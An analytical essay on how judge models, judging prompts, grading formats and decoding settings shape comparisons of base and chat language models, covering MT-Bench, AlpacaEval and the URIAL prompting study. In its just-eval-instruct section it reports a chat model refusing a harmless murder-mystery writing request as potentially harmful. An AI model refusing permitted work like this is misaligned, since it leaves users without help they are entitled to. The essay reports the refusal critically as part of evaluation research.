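# How the choice of judge model and judging prompt affects comparisons of base and chat models

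## Comparing base and chat models with a language model as judge

A base model is a large language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Given an instruction, it continues the text in which such an instruction might appear. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model usually repeats the question, makes up further questions, adds background, or answers in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful. Post-training uses instructions, preferences or rewards to turn a base model into an assistant, called a chat model here and an instruct or aligned model in many papers. A base model and the chat model made from it form a matched pair. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows one such pair, two versions of the small Ministral model, in which the base version treats the instruction as text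 to complete and the instruct version answers it.

The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of this process for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), followed by two much smaller stages that complete the base model. Post-training then has three steps: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; direct preference optimisation, which teaches it to favour the better of two answers; and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. For the larger model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9. The developers deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the second stage of base training, so a comparison of Olmo 3 Base with its chat version does not measure whatever the base model had already learned from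 that data.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Researchers compare matched pairs to learn how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from pretraining and how much from post-training. The best-known answer is the superficial alignment hypothesis. As Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) stated it in *LIMA*, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment (here, post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with users. If so, they reasoned, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

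To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 selected examples and asked crowd workers to compare its answers to 300 prompts with those of five other systems. The workers rated its answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, a figure that includes every tie. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same instructions and answers, it largely reproduced the workers' preferences, so judge scores have been part of the evidence from the start. Because the fine-tuned model had received some post-training, the experiment shows how little post-training can suffice, but not how the base model would have done without any.

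Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) objected in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that performance in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning keeps improving with more fine-tuning examples, following a power law. They also found that suitable post-training helps a model use new knowledge, and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

Part of this dispute comes from the undefined words "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

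C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

The program may contain a prompt, training data or a small set of extra weights. The hypothesis is then that, for many tasks that are complex without a model, a pretrained model makes this length small even when δ is high. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, for example, the three pretrained models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached its best score with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference, although the post-training data had included training problems for this benchmark.

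This version answers the objection about continued improvement, since a higher δ may need a longer program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used automatically marked tasks, but their definition accepts any scoring function. If a judge model supplies the score, both δ and the program's length still depend on which model is used and how it is prompted.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that a gain after post-training does not by itself show whether training made an already reachable behaviour more likely or brought a new behaviour within reach. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, examined the internal representations of six base models and their post-trained versions. Post-training left what the models represented about a text largely intact but changed how their answers used it. The change made them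 worse at judging whether a text was AI-written and better at judging whether negated statements were true. This partly supports the hypothesis, using evidence that a judge reading only the answers cannot provide.

### From an instruction to a reported number

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compare a base model, LLaMA-13B, with a chat model, Vicuna-13B, which they made by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on conversations that users shared from ChatGPT. In their opening example, a user asks what happens if the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B lists "increasing the money supply" three times in slightly different words. Vicuna-13B writes a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

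GPT-4 then compares both conversations and rates Vicuna's answer as more helpful, relevant and detailed. Few readers would disagree with that preference. But GPT-4 also rates the answer as accurate, even though it includes the claim that bond purchases may push up interest on mortgages and car loans. Bond purchases normally push those rates down. GPT-4's judgment therefore favors a well-formed answer despite a factual error, which is a problem if the aim is to separate format from knowledge.

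Zheng and colleagues tested models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with one follow-up each. Each model answered all 160 turns. GPT-4 graded one model's answers at a time on a scale from 1 to 10, a format known as single-answer grading. LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61 and Vicuna-13B averaged 6.39. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the same two models scored 47.0 and 52.1. The contrast was sharper for a smaller Vicuna fine-tuned on only 3,000 conversations, which scored 5.95 on MT-Bench against 2.74 for its base model, and 37.3 on MMLU against 35.2. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small, high-quality set of conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly without raising its MMLU score much.

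Those averages depend on several decisions, including the choice of judge model and the instructions it receives. Zheng and colleagues chose GPT-4 partly because its pairwise verdicts matched those of human experts in 85% of cases in which neither side declared a tie, compared with 81% between two experts. They instructed GPT-4 to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but did not specify how much each should count.

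Evaluators also choose a grading format. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore the length of the answers in their pairwise instructions, but not in their single-answer instructions. Because judges often favour an answer for its position, they ran each pairwise comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

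Pairwise results usually appear as a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, measures it against a reference model, a fixed opponent that every evaluated model meets. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

win rate(m, b) = 100 · E_x[ f(z_m, z_b, x) ],

where z_m and z_b are the answers of the evaluated model and the reference model to instruction x, f is the judge's probability of preferring z_m, and E_x is the average over instructions. A model that meets itself scores 50, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 70 into 30.

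Finally, evaluators must choose how to count ties, usually as half a win. This choice can matter a good deal because the grading format affects how many ties there are. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers separately gave the same score to both answers in 67% of pairs responding to the same prompt, while asking directly which answer was better almost always produced a winner. With 67% ties, each counted as half a win, a model that won every untied pair would have a win rate of only 66.5%.

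A related rule turns scores into wins. JudgeArena, an open-source program that runs several of these benchmarks with interchangeable judges, asks the judge for two scores from 0 to 10. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, convert the scores into a probability that answer B is better:

P(B better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(s_B − s_A))).

Equal scores give 0.5, and scores of 8 and 5 give 0.71. A chat model that beat its base model by three points on every question would therefore have a win rate of 71% under this rule and 100% under a simple count of wins. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that JudgeArena's results are not directly comparable with the benchmarks' published leaderboards, because JudgeArena replaces the original judging protocols with its own.

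The evaluation setup consists of the judge model, instructions, grading format, answer order, reference model and tie rule. Single-answer grading doesn't need a reference model or answer order, and it needs a tie rule only if someone converts the scores into wins.

### The gap and three claims about it

Let S_c(m) be the score of model m under evaluation setup c. The base–chat gap is

G(c) = S_c(chat) − S_c(base).

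For LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench, G is 6.39 − 2.61 = 3.78 points on a ten-point scale. If the judge compares the two models' answers directly and ties count as half a win, the win rates add up to 100, and G is twice the chat model's win rate minus 100. The win rates of 71% and 100% above then correspond to gaps of about 42 and 100 points.

A study may use such numbers to make three different claims. It may claim that the chat model is better, which depends only on the sign of G, or that post-training adds a lot or a little, which depends on the size of G. It may also rank the two models among others, which depends on the other models' scores as well as G.

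As an invented example, suppose a judge's score is a weighted average of style and correctness marks. The chat model deserves 9 for style and 6 for correctness, the base model 4 and 7, and a third model 7 and 7. Only the weight on style changes between setups, as it might if someone rewrote the judge's instructions.

| Weight on style | Chat model | Base model | Third model | G(c) | Rank of chat model |
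|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.50 | 5.50 | 7.00 | +2.00 | 1st |
| 25% | 6.75 | 6.25 | 7.00 | +0.50 | 2nd |
| 10% | 6.30 | 6.70 | 7.00 | −0.40 | 3rd |

From the first row to the second, the chat model stays ahead of the base model, but the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size and the chat model loses first place. In the last row the gap changes sign, putting the base model ahead. With style weight w, the gap is G = 5w − (1 − w) = 6w − 1, so the reversal comes at a weight of one sixth. The answers are the same in every row. Changing the weight can reverse the order only because each model is better on one of the two qualities.

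The three claims bear differently on the superficial alignment hypothesis. Both its supporters and its critics expect a chat model to beat an unprompted base model. Claims about the size of the gap are more informative, for instance that a prompt closes most of it, or that a prompted base model matches its chat version. If the two models match, G is close to zero, and a small change in the setup can flip its sign.

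The sign also depends on what S measures. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) scored matched pairs of base and post-trained models on how well they predict human behaviour, and the base model did better in almost every direct comparison. This is compatible with a judge preferring the chat model's answers, since the two scores measure different things.

### Generation choices and judging choices

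Generation choices can change G as much as the evaluation setup can. They include the prompt given to the model being evaluated and the decoding settings, which control how that model picks each next token.

Base models are especially sensitive to decoding settings such as temperature, which governs how often a model picks less likely tokens. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) varied temperature and other decoding settings for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and its instruct version. The base model's MT-Bench scores depended heavily on the settings, while the instruct model's barely changed. At temperature zero, the base model scored 6.61 out of 10 on first-turn questions with no examples in its prompt. A researcher who samples both models at a high temperature will therefore tend to report a larger gap than one who uses temperature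 zero, even with the same judge.

The prompt is a harder problem because a base model has no chat template, the fixed markup that a chat model expects around a conversation. Researchers can give both models the same plain prompt, which takes the chat model out of its usual format, or give each model a prompt that suits it, such as the three-example prompt that Lin and colleagues designed for base models. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tried both on a task in which models list every acceptable answer. With one shared prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.384 and its instruct version scored 0.382. The instruct version scored 0.417 with its own template. Whether post-training helped on this task depends on which comparison one thinks is fair, and I don't expect a better judge to settle that.

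Chat models' win rates also depend on the prompt. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%. Averaging over prompts is a partial remedy, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses when it tests the propensities of base models.

It follows that a study which changes both kinds of choice at once cannot credit the difference to the judge. Write G(g, c) for the gap under generation choices g and evaluation setup c. The difference between two studies then splits into two parts:

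G(g₂, c₂) − G(g₁, c₁) = [G(g₂, c₂) − G(g₁, c₂)] + [G(g₁, c₂) − G(g₁, c₁)].

The first bracket is the effect of generating the answers differently, and the second is the effect of judging the same answers differently. The difference between two published gaps gives only the sum of these effects. Separating them requires regrading the first study's answers under the second study's judging setup, which is possible only if those answers were saved.

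## Prompted base models against chat models on just-eval-instruct

In December 2023, Lin and colleagues reported that a suitable prompt alone can make a base model match, and sometimes beat, its chat version. Their work is the source of the claim that about a page of text can replace most of what post-training does for an assistant. The models are old, but the comparison is useful because the researchers had the same three matched pairs of base and chat models judged in more than one way, and the results don't always agree.

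### The prompt

Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"), puts the same 1,011 tokens of text before every user's question. The text begins with a system prompt, a general description of the assistant's role, which they adapted from Llama-2-chat's. In it they ask for helpful, honest and safe answers that are well structured, detailed and engaging in tone.

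Three example questions follow, each with an answer. One asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer is a refusal that suggests talking to someone or going to the authorities. Another asks how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and a third asks for common types of renewable energy. The answers to these two open with a greeting, give a numbered list with a short heading for each item, and close with a summary and an offer of further help. The user's actual question comes next in the same layout, and the base model continues the document by answering it.

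The style of the examples in the prompt affects scores a good deal. On the 1-to-5 scale described below, Lin and colleagues measured an average of 2.90 for Llama-2-7B when the prompt held only the question in a simple template. Three plainly written examples raised the average to 3.18, and three examples retrieved from a collection of 800,000 to resemble each question raised it to 3.72. URIAL's fixed examples raised it to 4.33. The chat version scored 4.47, so URIAL closed about nine tenths of the original gap. The exact choice of examples seems to matter less, since Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL's examples and 4.64 with a different set of three in the same style.

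### Six scores from two judges

The test set, just-eval-instruct, has 1,000 instructions. Of these, 800 are ordinary requests: 420 from AlpacaEval, 300 from the LIMA test set and 80 from MT-Bench. The other 200 are designed to draw out harmful answers. Lin and colleagues generated all answers at temperature zero.

GPT-4 graded the answers to the 800 ordinary requests one at a time, scoring each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, with a short reason for each score. ChatGPT graded the answers to the other 200 requests for safety alone. AI2 Mosaic, the Allen Institute team behind the project, also made the scoring program, *just eval*, which specifies the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

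The table gives the average scores and the gap between the base and chat models, which is negative when the prompted base model scores higher. The last column leaves out safety.

| Base model | Prompted base model | Chat model | Gap, six aspects | Gap, without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 | −0.19 | −0.20 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | +0.14 | +0.02 |

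The prompted base model did better than the chat model in two of the three pairs. Lin and colleagues concluded that when the base model is strong, post-training "may not be as crucial for alignment as previously believed", at least for the kinds of request they tested. They expected that coding, mathematics and interactive agent work might still need post-training.

Each aspect counts for a sixth of the average, including safety, which has its own judge and instructions. For Llama-2-7B, safety accounts for about 90% of the chat model's overall lead over the prompted base model. The chat model scored a perfect 5.00 for safety and the base model 4.29, while the two were nearly equal on the five aspects that GPT-4 graded. Adding five more examples to the prompt, one of them about safety, raised the base model's safety score to 4.97 but lowered its other five scores.

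The result also depends on which chat model the prompted base model is compared with. Vicuna-7B, which is also built on Llama-2-7B, beat the prompted base model by 0.09 on the five ordinary aspects, while Meta's chat version beat it by 0.02. Most of Vicuna's advantage was in helpfulness, factuality and depth.

The small gaps are hard to interpret partly because the scores cluster near the top of the scale. The prompted Llama-2-70B scored 4.74, GPT-3.5 Turbo 4.75 and the better of two GPT-4 versions 4.80. These models were not that close in general. On MT-Bench, Llama-2-70B scored 7.11 with the same prompting method, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.94. If the scale barely separates GPT-3.5 from GPT-4, a gap of 0.07 between two versions of Llama could correspond to a small difference in quality or a fairly large one.

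URIAL also overlaps with the judge's instructions. It prompts the base model to give well-structured, detailed answers in an engaging tone. GPT-4's instructions define clarity partly as good structure, depth as detail and thoroughness, and engagement as sounding engaging and natural. The base model's prompt therefore described fairly well three of the five qualities that GPT-4 graded. The chat models received their developers' recommended system prompts, where these existed.

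Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such system prompts may make some chat models more cautious. In their example, a user wants a good twist for a murder mystery. Llama-2-70B-chat refused, saying that murder mysteries might cause harm or discomfort, and GPT-4 gave it 1 for helpfulness. The prompted base model offered ten ideas, several of them nearly identical, and got 5. Lin and colleagues attribute the refusal to post-training, which is plausible, but they did not check by running the chat model without its system prompt.

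### The human comparison

Lin and colleagues also sampled 100 of the instructions and asked people which model's answer was better, or whether they were the same. For Mistral-7B, people preferred the prompted base model in 20.0% of comparisons and the chat model in 8.9%, with 71.1% ties. For Llama-2-70B, the figures were 16.5%, 8.4% and 75.1%. If ties count as half a win, the prompted base models' win rates are about 56% and 54%. They did not run a human comparison for Llama-2-7B, the one pair in which the chat model had the higher average.

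A simple test shows how much weight these preferences can bear. Let B be the number of comparisons that the prompted base model wins and C the number that the chat model wins. If neither model is really preferred, each win is equally likely to go either way, and

z = (C − B) / √(C + B)

falls outside the range from −1.96 to +1.96 only about 5% of the time. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of human judgments. It cannot have been exactly 100 for each pair, since every share would then be a whole percentage, but 100 is a reasonable number to try. It gives z = −2.1 for Mistral-7B and −1.6 for Llama-2-70B. The Mistral preference is thus borderline and the Llama preference could easily be chance. If several people judged each instruction, there were more judgments, but they were not independent of one another and the formula would overstate the evidence.

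Lin and colleagues report that human comparisons agreed with GPT-based judgments 87.8% of the time. This is less impressive than it looks, because people called nearly three quarters of the pairs ties. An evaluator who always answered "same" would have agreed with them in 71% of the Mistral comparisons and 75% of the Llama ones. Lin and colleagues also don't explain how they turned several GPT scores for each answer into a single verdict on a pair. People approved 94.1% of the reasons GPT-4 gave for its scores, but approving a reason is easier than reaching the same score independently.

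### The head-to-head results

The project's code repository also has results from a judge that compared the two models' answers directly. AI2 Mosaic lists the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the same three pairs and six aspects. All 54 percentages correspond to whole numbers of comparisons out of 805, and the repository's scripts for these results run AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions. The comparisons therefore used the full AlpacaEval set, not just-eval-instruct.

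The next table shows both sets of results. Single-answer gaps are in points on the 1-to-5 scale. Pairwise gaps are the chat model's share of wins minus the prompted base model's, in percentage points. Bold marks pairwise gaps with z outside ±1.96.

| Aspect | Mistral-7B, single | Mistral-7B, pairwise | Llama-2-7B, single | Llama-2-7B, pairwise | Llama-2-70B, single | Llama-2-70B, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
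| Helpfulness | −0.21 | −2.7 | −0.12 | −5.1 | −0.22 | **−12.8** |
| Clarity | −0.02 | **−5.3** | +0.02 | **−9.8** | −0.03 | **−8.1** |
| Factuality | −0.21 | +2.4 | +0.10 | +1.9 | −0.11 | 0.0 |
| Depth | −0.29 | −4.8 | +0.03 | **−7.3** | −0.02 | **−11.9** |
| Engagement | −0.27 | −3.5 | +0.05 | **−9.8** | −0.10 | **−11.4** |
| Safety | −0.17 | −0.6 | +0.71 | +0.9 | +0.04 | +0.9 |

The pairwise results broadly support Lin and colleagues. Every gap in bold favours the prompted base model, and none of the chat model's leads clearly exceeds sampling error. But the sign of the gap changes in four places, once towards the chat model and three times towards the prompted base model.

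The change towards the chat model is in the factuality results for Mistral-7B. When GPT-4 scored answers singly, the prompted base model led by 4.50 to 4.29. In the pairwise comparison, the chat model won 118 times (14.66%) and the base model 99 times (12.30%), with 588 ties. If the two models were equally likely to win, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five (z = 1.3), so the pairwise results don't show that the chat model is more accurate.

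The base model's advantage in single-answer scoring did not carry over to the pairwise comparison. A 95% interval for the pairwise gap runs from −1.2 to +5.9 points, so the prompted base model's lead on these instructions is at most slight. Its single-answer lead, however, is too large to be sampling error. Lin and colleagues published no error margins, but the scoring scale limits how large they could be. Scores between 1 and 5 with mean μ have a variance of at most (5 − μ)(μ − 1), which gives standard deviations of at most 1.32 and 1.53 for the two models. Even if their scores moved in exactly opposite directions, the standard error of the difference over 800 instructions would be at most (1.32 + 1.53)/√800 = 0.10. The observed difference of 0.21 is about twice that upper limit, and probably several times the true standard error.

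Llama-2-70B shows the same pattern. Its prompted base model scored 0.11 higher than the chat model on factuality when the judge graded answers one at a time, and each model won 76 times in the pairwise comparison.

The murder mystery example suggests one reason why the factuality lead might appear when answers are scored separately and disappear when they are compared in pairs, though this is a guess from a single published example. GPT-4 gave the prompted base model's list of plot twists 5 for factuality, although it wrote that the list contained no factual information. It gave the chat model's refusal 3, although it wrote that the refusal contained no factual errors. Neither answer made many factual claims, so the two-point difference probably reflects how useful GPT-4 rated them. GPT-4 also wrote all five scores in one reply, starting with helpfulness, so an early low score could have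 lowered the later ones. A pairwise judge can call a tie on factuality, as it did in 67% to 81% of cases.

It also weakens a claim by Lin and colleagues about forgetting. When they asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name, Mistral's chat version said no, while the prompted base model correctly named Meta. They took this as a sign that fine-tuning had made the model forget. If such losses were common, the chat model should have lost more factuality comparisons than it won.

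For Llama-2-7B, the depth result shifts the other way, toward the prompted base model. The chat model led by 3.91 to 3.88 in single-answer grading, a difference well within sampling error if the two answers' scores differed on even a fifth of the instructions. In the pairwise comparison, the prompted base model won 389 times (48.32%) and the chat model 330 times (40.99%), giving a z of −2.2, which passes the usual significance threshold. But with 18 comparisons in the table, about one would pass by chance even if the judge were equally likely to pick either model. Correcting for this would raise the threshold to about 3, and the depth result would no longer pass.

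Clarity and engagement for Llama-2-7B would still pass, with z at −3.6 and −3.2. In single-answer grading, the chat model led on both by 0.05 or less. These are the firmest sign changes in the table, but they go from almost no gap to a moderate one, and crowding at the top of the scale may be enough to produce them. The average clarity scores were 4.81 and 4.83, so if scores were whole numbers, at most 19% of one model's answers and 17% of the other's scored below 5. The two models' clarity scores therefore differed on at most 36% of instructions, but the pairwise judge named a clearer answer in 59% of comparisons.

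### What else changed between the two sets of results

The grading format can't explain all of this, because several other things changed too. Only about half of the 800 ordinary requests in just-eval-instruct come from AlpacaEval, and Lin and colleagues removed near-duplicates from that half. For safety, the change of instructions probably matters most. The single-answer safety scores come from 200 attempts to get harmful answers, whereas AlpacaEval consists mostly of ordinary requests. At least 95.9% of the safety comparisons on AlpacaEval were ties, and the large safety gap for Llama-2-7B shrank there to 20 wins against 13.

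The prompt probably changed as well. The paper's experiments used inst_1k, but the repository's example script for running Mistral on AlpacaEval uses a later version, inst_1k_v4, which AI2 Mosaic describes as safer. The script also sets the temperature to 0.3 instead of zero. The tables don't record either setting, though their results probably used the script's. The paper's Llama-2-70B had its weights compressed to four bits, but the repository's labels don't indicate that this was still the case.

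The answers in the repository differ from those in the paper. In the paper, the prompted Mistral-7B wrote answers 20% longer than its chat version's, at 186 words against 155. In the repository, the difference is only 3%, at 1,106 characters against 1,074. Judges often reward detail, so this smaller difference may partly explain why Mistral's pairwise leads are so modest. Length cannot explain the results for the two Llama models, whose chat versions wrote the longer answers in both the paper and the repository and still lost most of the comparisons.

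The largest uncertainty is how the pairwise results were judged. GPT-4 produced the five ordinary single-answer scores, but for the pairwise comparisons AI2 Mosaic does not give the judge, the judging prompt or the order of the answers. The prompted base model leads on helpfulness, clarity, depth and engagement in all three pairs. A judge that favoured the first answer would produce this pattern if the base model's answer always came first. This bias would have less effect on factuality and safety, where most verdicts are ties. The z test cannot detect it, because the test only measures the error from using a limited number of instructions.

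So both the generation choices and the evaluation setup differ, and the published percentages show only their combined effect.

### The chat model's words in the base model's ranking

Lin and colleagues had a second line of evidence, which needs no judge. They let the chat model write an answer, always taking its most probable next token. At each position they gave the base model the question and everything the chat model had written so far, and looked up where the chat model's next token stood in the base model's own ranking. In symbols, if the answer is o₁, o₂, …, then the rank η at position t is the place of oₜ when all tokens are sorted by

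P_base( · | question, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁).

A position counts as unshifted if η = 1, marginal if η is 2 or 3, and shifted if η is greater than 3. The table gives the results for three pairs, and those for the first pair come from 1,000 test examples.

| Base and chat model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
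| Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

The frequently shifted tokens include "Thank", "However", "cannot" and the marker that ends an answer. In the answer to a question about the smallest dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about its size and weight were at unshifted positions. Shifts were also more common near the start of an answer than later. Lin and colleagues took this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the base model seemed able to produce the facts given only the right opening. This led them to try URIAL.

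These shares have an advantage over the scores because they don't depend on the judge or rubric. They are good evidence that the base model can supply much of the content of a chat model's answer. They are much weaker evidence of how good an answer the base model would write by itself, for several reasons.

When the base model would choose a different token from the chat model, the procedure discards the base model's token and continues from the chat model's. At the average rate of disagreement for Llama-2-7B, this would happen at about 67 positions in a 300-token answer, and any of those different tokens could have changed the rest of the answer.

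The shares also count every token equally, although some matter far more than others. In the Facebook example, the wrong answer begins with "No" and the right one with "Yes". Two models could differ on that first token, and so on whether the company changed its name, even if they agreed on every later token when given the same preceding text. A high percentage of unshifted tokens is therefore compatible with a large difference in accuracy.

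Lin and colleagues also did not report a baseline for how often the base model's first choice matches text from an unrelated model or a human writer. Much of any fluent text is predictable from what precedes it, because words have endings and common phrases have usual completions. The 77.7% figure would be weak evidence of a special relationship between a base model and its chat version if that baseline were 75%, and much stronger evidence if it were 50%.

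Finally, comparing single tokens misses changes in what a whole answer covers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) found that post-training suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful content and produces longer answers that combine information from several base-model answers. Once a piece of information in such an answer has begun, the base model might easily continue it, so most tokens would be unshifted. But a user who asks the base model once would get only some of the pieces, and a judge grading for depth or helpfulness could reasonably prefer the chat model's answer.

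## The same prompting method on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0

Lin and colleagues ran their main comparison on their own test set. In May 2024, Zhao and colleagues tried the same URIAL prompt on two established benchmarks, and the chat models did much better against the prompted base models than in the earlier comparison. Part of the change comes from how the two benchmarks grade answers, but at least as much comes from their questions and how the base models generate text.

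### What the two benchmarks measure

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. In one question, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii in the first turn, then rewrite it in the second so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

The scores, from 1 to 10 for each turn, depend heavily on the judge. Zheng and colleagues warned that single-answer scores would probably shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changed. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), systematic differences between judges account for roughly a hundred times as much variation on MT-Bench as the residual randomness in a single judge call. However, a new judge changes the gap between the base and chat models only if it shifts their scores by different amounts.

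AlpacaEval 2.0 has only single-turn instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo both supplies the reference answers and acts as judge. The order of the two answers is random, so position bias should roughly average out. Judges also tend to favour longer answers, and Dubois and colleagues correct for this with a logistic regression. For a model m, the reference model b and an instruction x, they fit

P(m preferred) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

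Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the θ terms represent each model's general quality. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently. Setting Δ to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's.

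The length-control correction changes neither the answers nor the judge's verdicts, so any difference it makes is purely a judging effect. It can reverse the ranking of two models. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash leads GPT-4o by 71.7% to 45.5% on the ordinary win rate but trails it by 53.9% to 55.4% with length control.

Length control makes it harder to raise a win rate by padding answers. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers moved its ordinary win rate by about 41 points, but its length-controlled win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. It doesn't entirely remove the effect of length, because in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested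 length still moved one chat model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. And since Chatbot Arena compares chat assistants, a high correlation with it is weak evidence that AlpacaEval measures base models well.

### Nine matched pairs on MT-Bench

Zhao and colleagues compared base models, prompted using URIAL, with chat models that the same developers released. The table lists the eight pairs in the first version of their paper.

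| Base model | First turn, prompted base | First turn, chat | Second turn, prompted base | Second turn, chat | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 | +1.70 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | +0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 | +2.11 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | +2.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | +0.18 |
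| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 | +1.37 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 | +0.81 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | +2.49 |

A later version adds Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 6.13 with URIAL, compared with 8.00 for its chat version. This brings the total to nine pairs, and the chat model has the higher average in all of them. On the first turn alone, the prompted base model scores higher than the chat model for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1.

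These are the two pairs in which the prompted base model also had the higher average on just-eval-instruct, where GPT-4 also did most of the judging, though with different instructions and a different scale. So in these pairs the base model leads on single-turn questions in both benchmarks, and the chat model moves ahead on MT-Bench because of the second turn. Zhao and colleagues suggest that base models do worse on follow-ups because URIAL's examples contain none. That is plausible, since the gap is larger on the second turn in all eight pairs.

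With URIAL, Llama-3-70B averages 6.40, below the older Llama-2-70B at 7.11, although it scores slightly higher on the first turn. Almost three quarters of the gap between Llama-3-70B and its chat version comes from the second turn. From the averages alone, a researcher might conclude that Meta's newer base model was worse, or that its newer post-training added far more than the older post-training did. The first-turn gap did grow between the two generations, from −0.24 to +1.25, but the second-turn gap grew much more.

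The prompted base models' two first-turn leads are not secure. They total about 19 and 14 points over 80 questions, and a single bad answer can lower a model's total by up to 9 points. The narrowest average gap, 0.09 points for Llama-2-70B, is no more secure. When Zhao and colleagues rescored the chat version of Mistral-7B-v0.2, it averaged 7.55 over three runs, 0.09 below the score in the first version of their paper. They also took most of the prompted base models' scores from the URIAL repository, so the two scores in a pair may come from GPT-4 runs made at different times.

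The gaps also depend on the kind of question. For Llama-3-70B, the chat model leads by about 3.5 points in coding, mathematics and extraction. Leaving out those three categories reduces the average gap from 2.34 to 1.62, so they explain less than half of the chat model's lead. GPT-4 is also a doubtful judge of mathematics. Zheng and colleagues tested it on ten maths questions, with the answers shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution.

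A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks knowledge. With the same URIAL prompt, the GPT-4 base model scored 5.93 in the humanities and Llama-2-7B scored 8.08. Llama-2-7B probably didn't know more about the humanities. The GPT-4 base model more likely had trouble with the format, particularly on the second turn, where it did badly overall.

The chat models in the table did not receive the URIAL prompt. When Zhao and colleagues gave it to Mistral-7B-v0.2's chat version, the model's first-turn score fell from 7.92 to 7.58. If both models received the same prompt, the first-turn gap would be 0.59 instead of 1.07.

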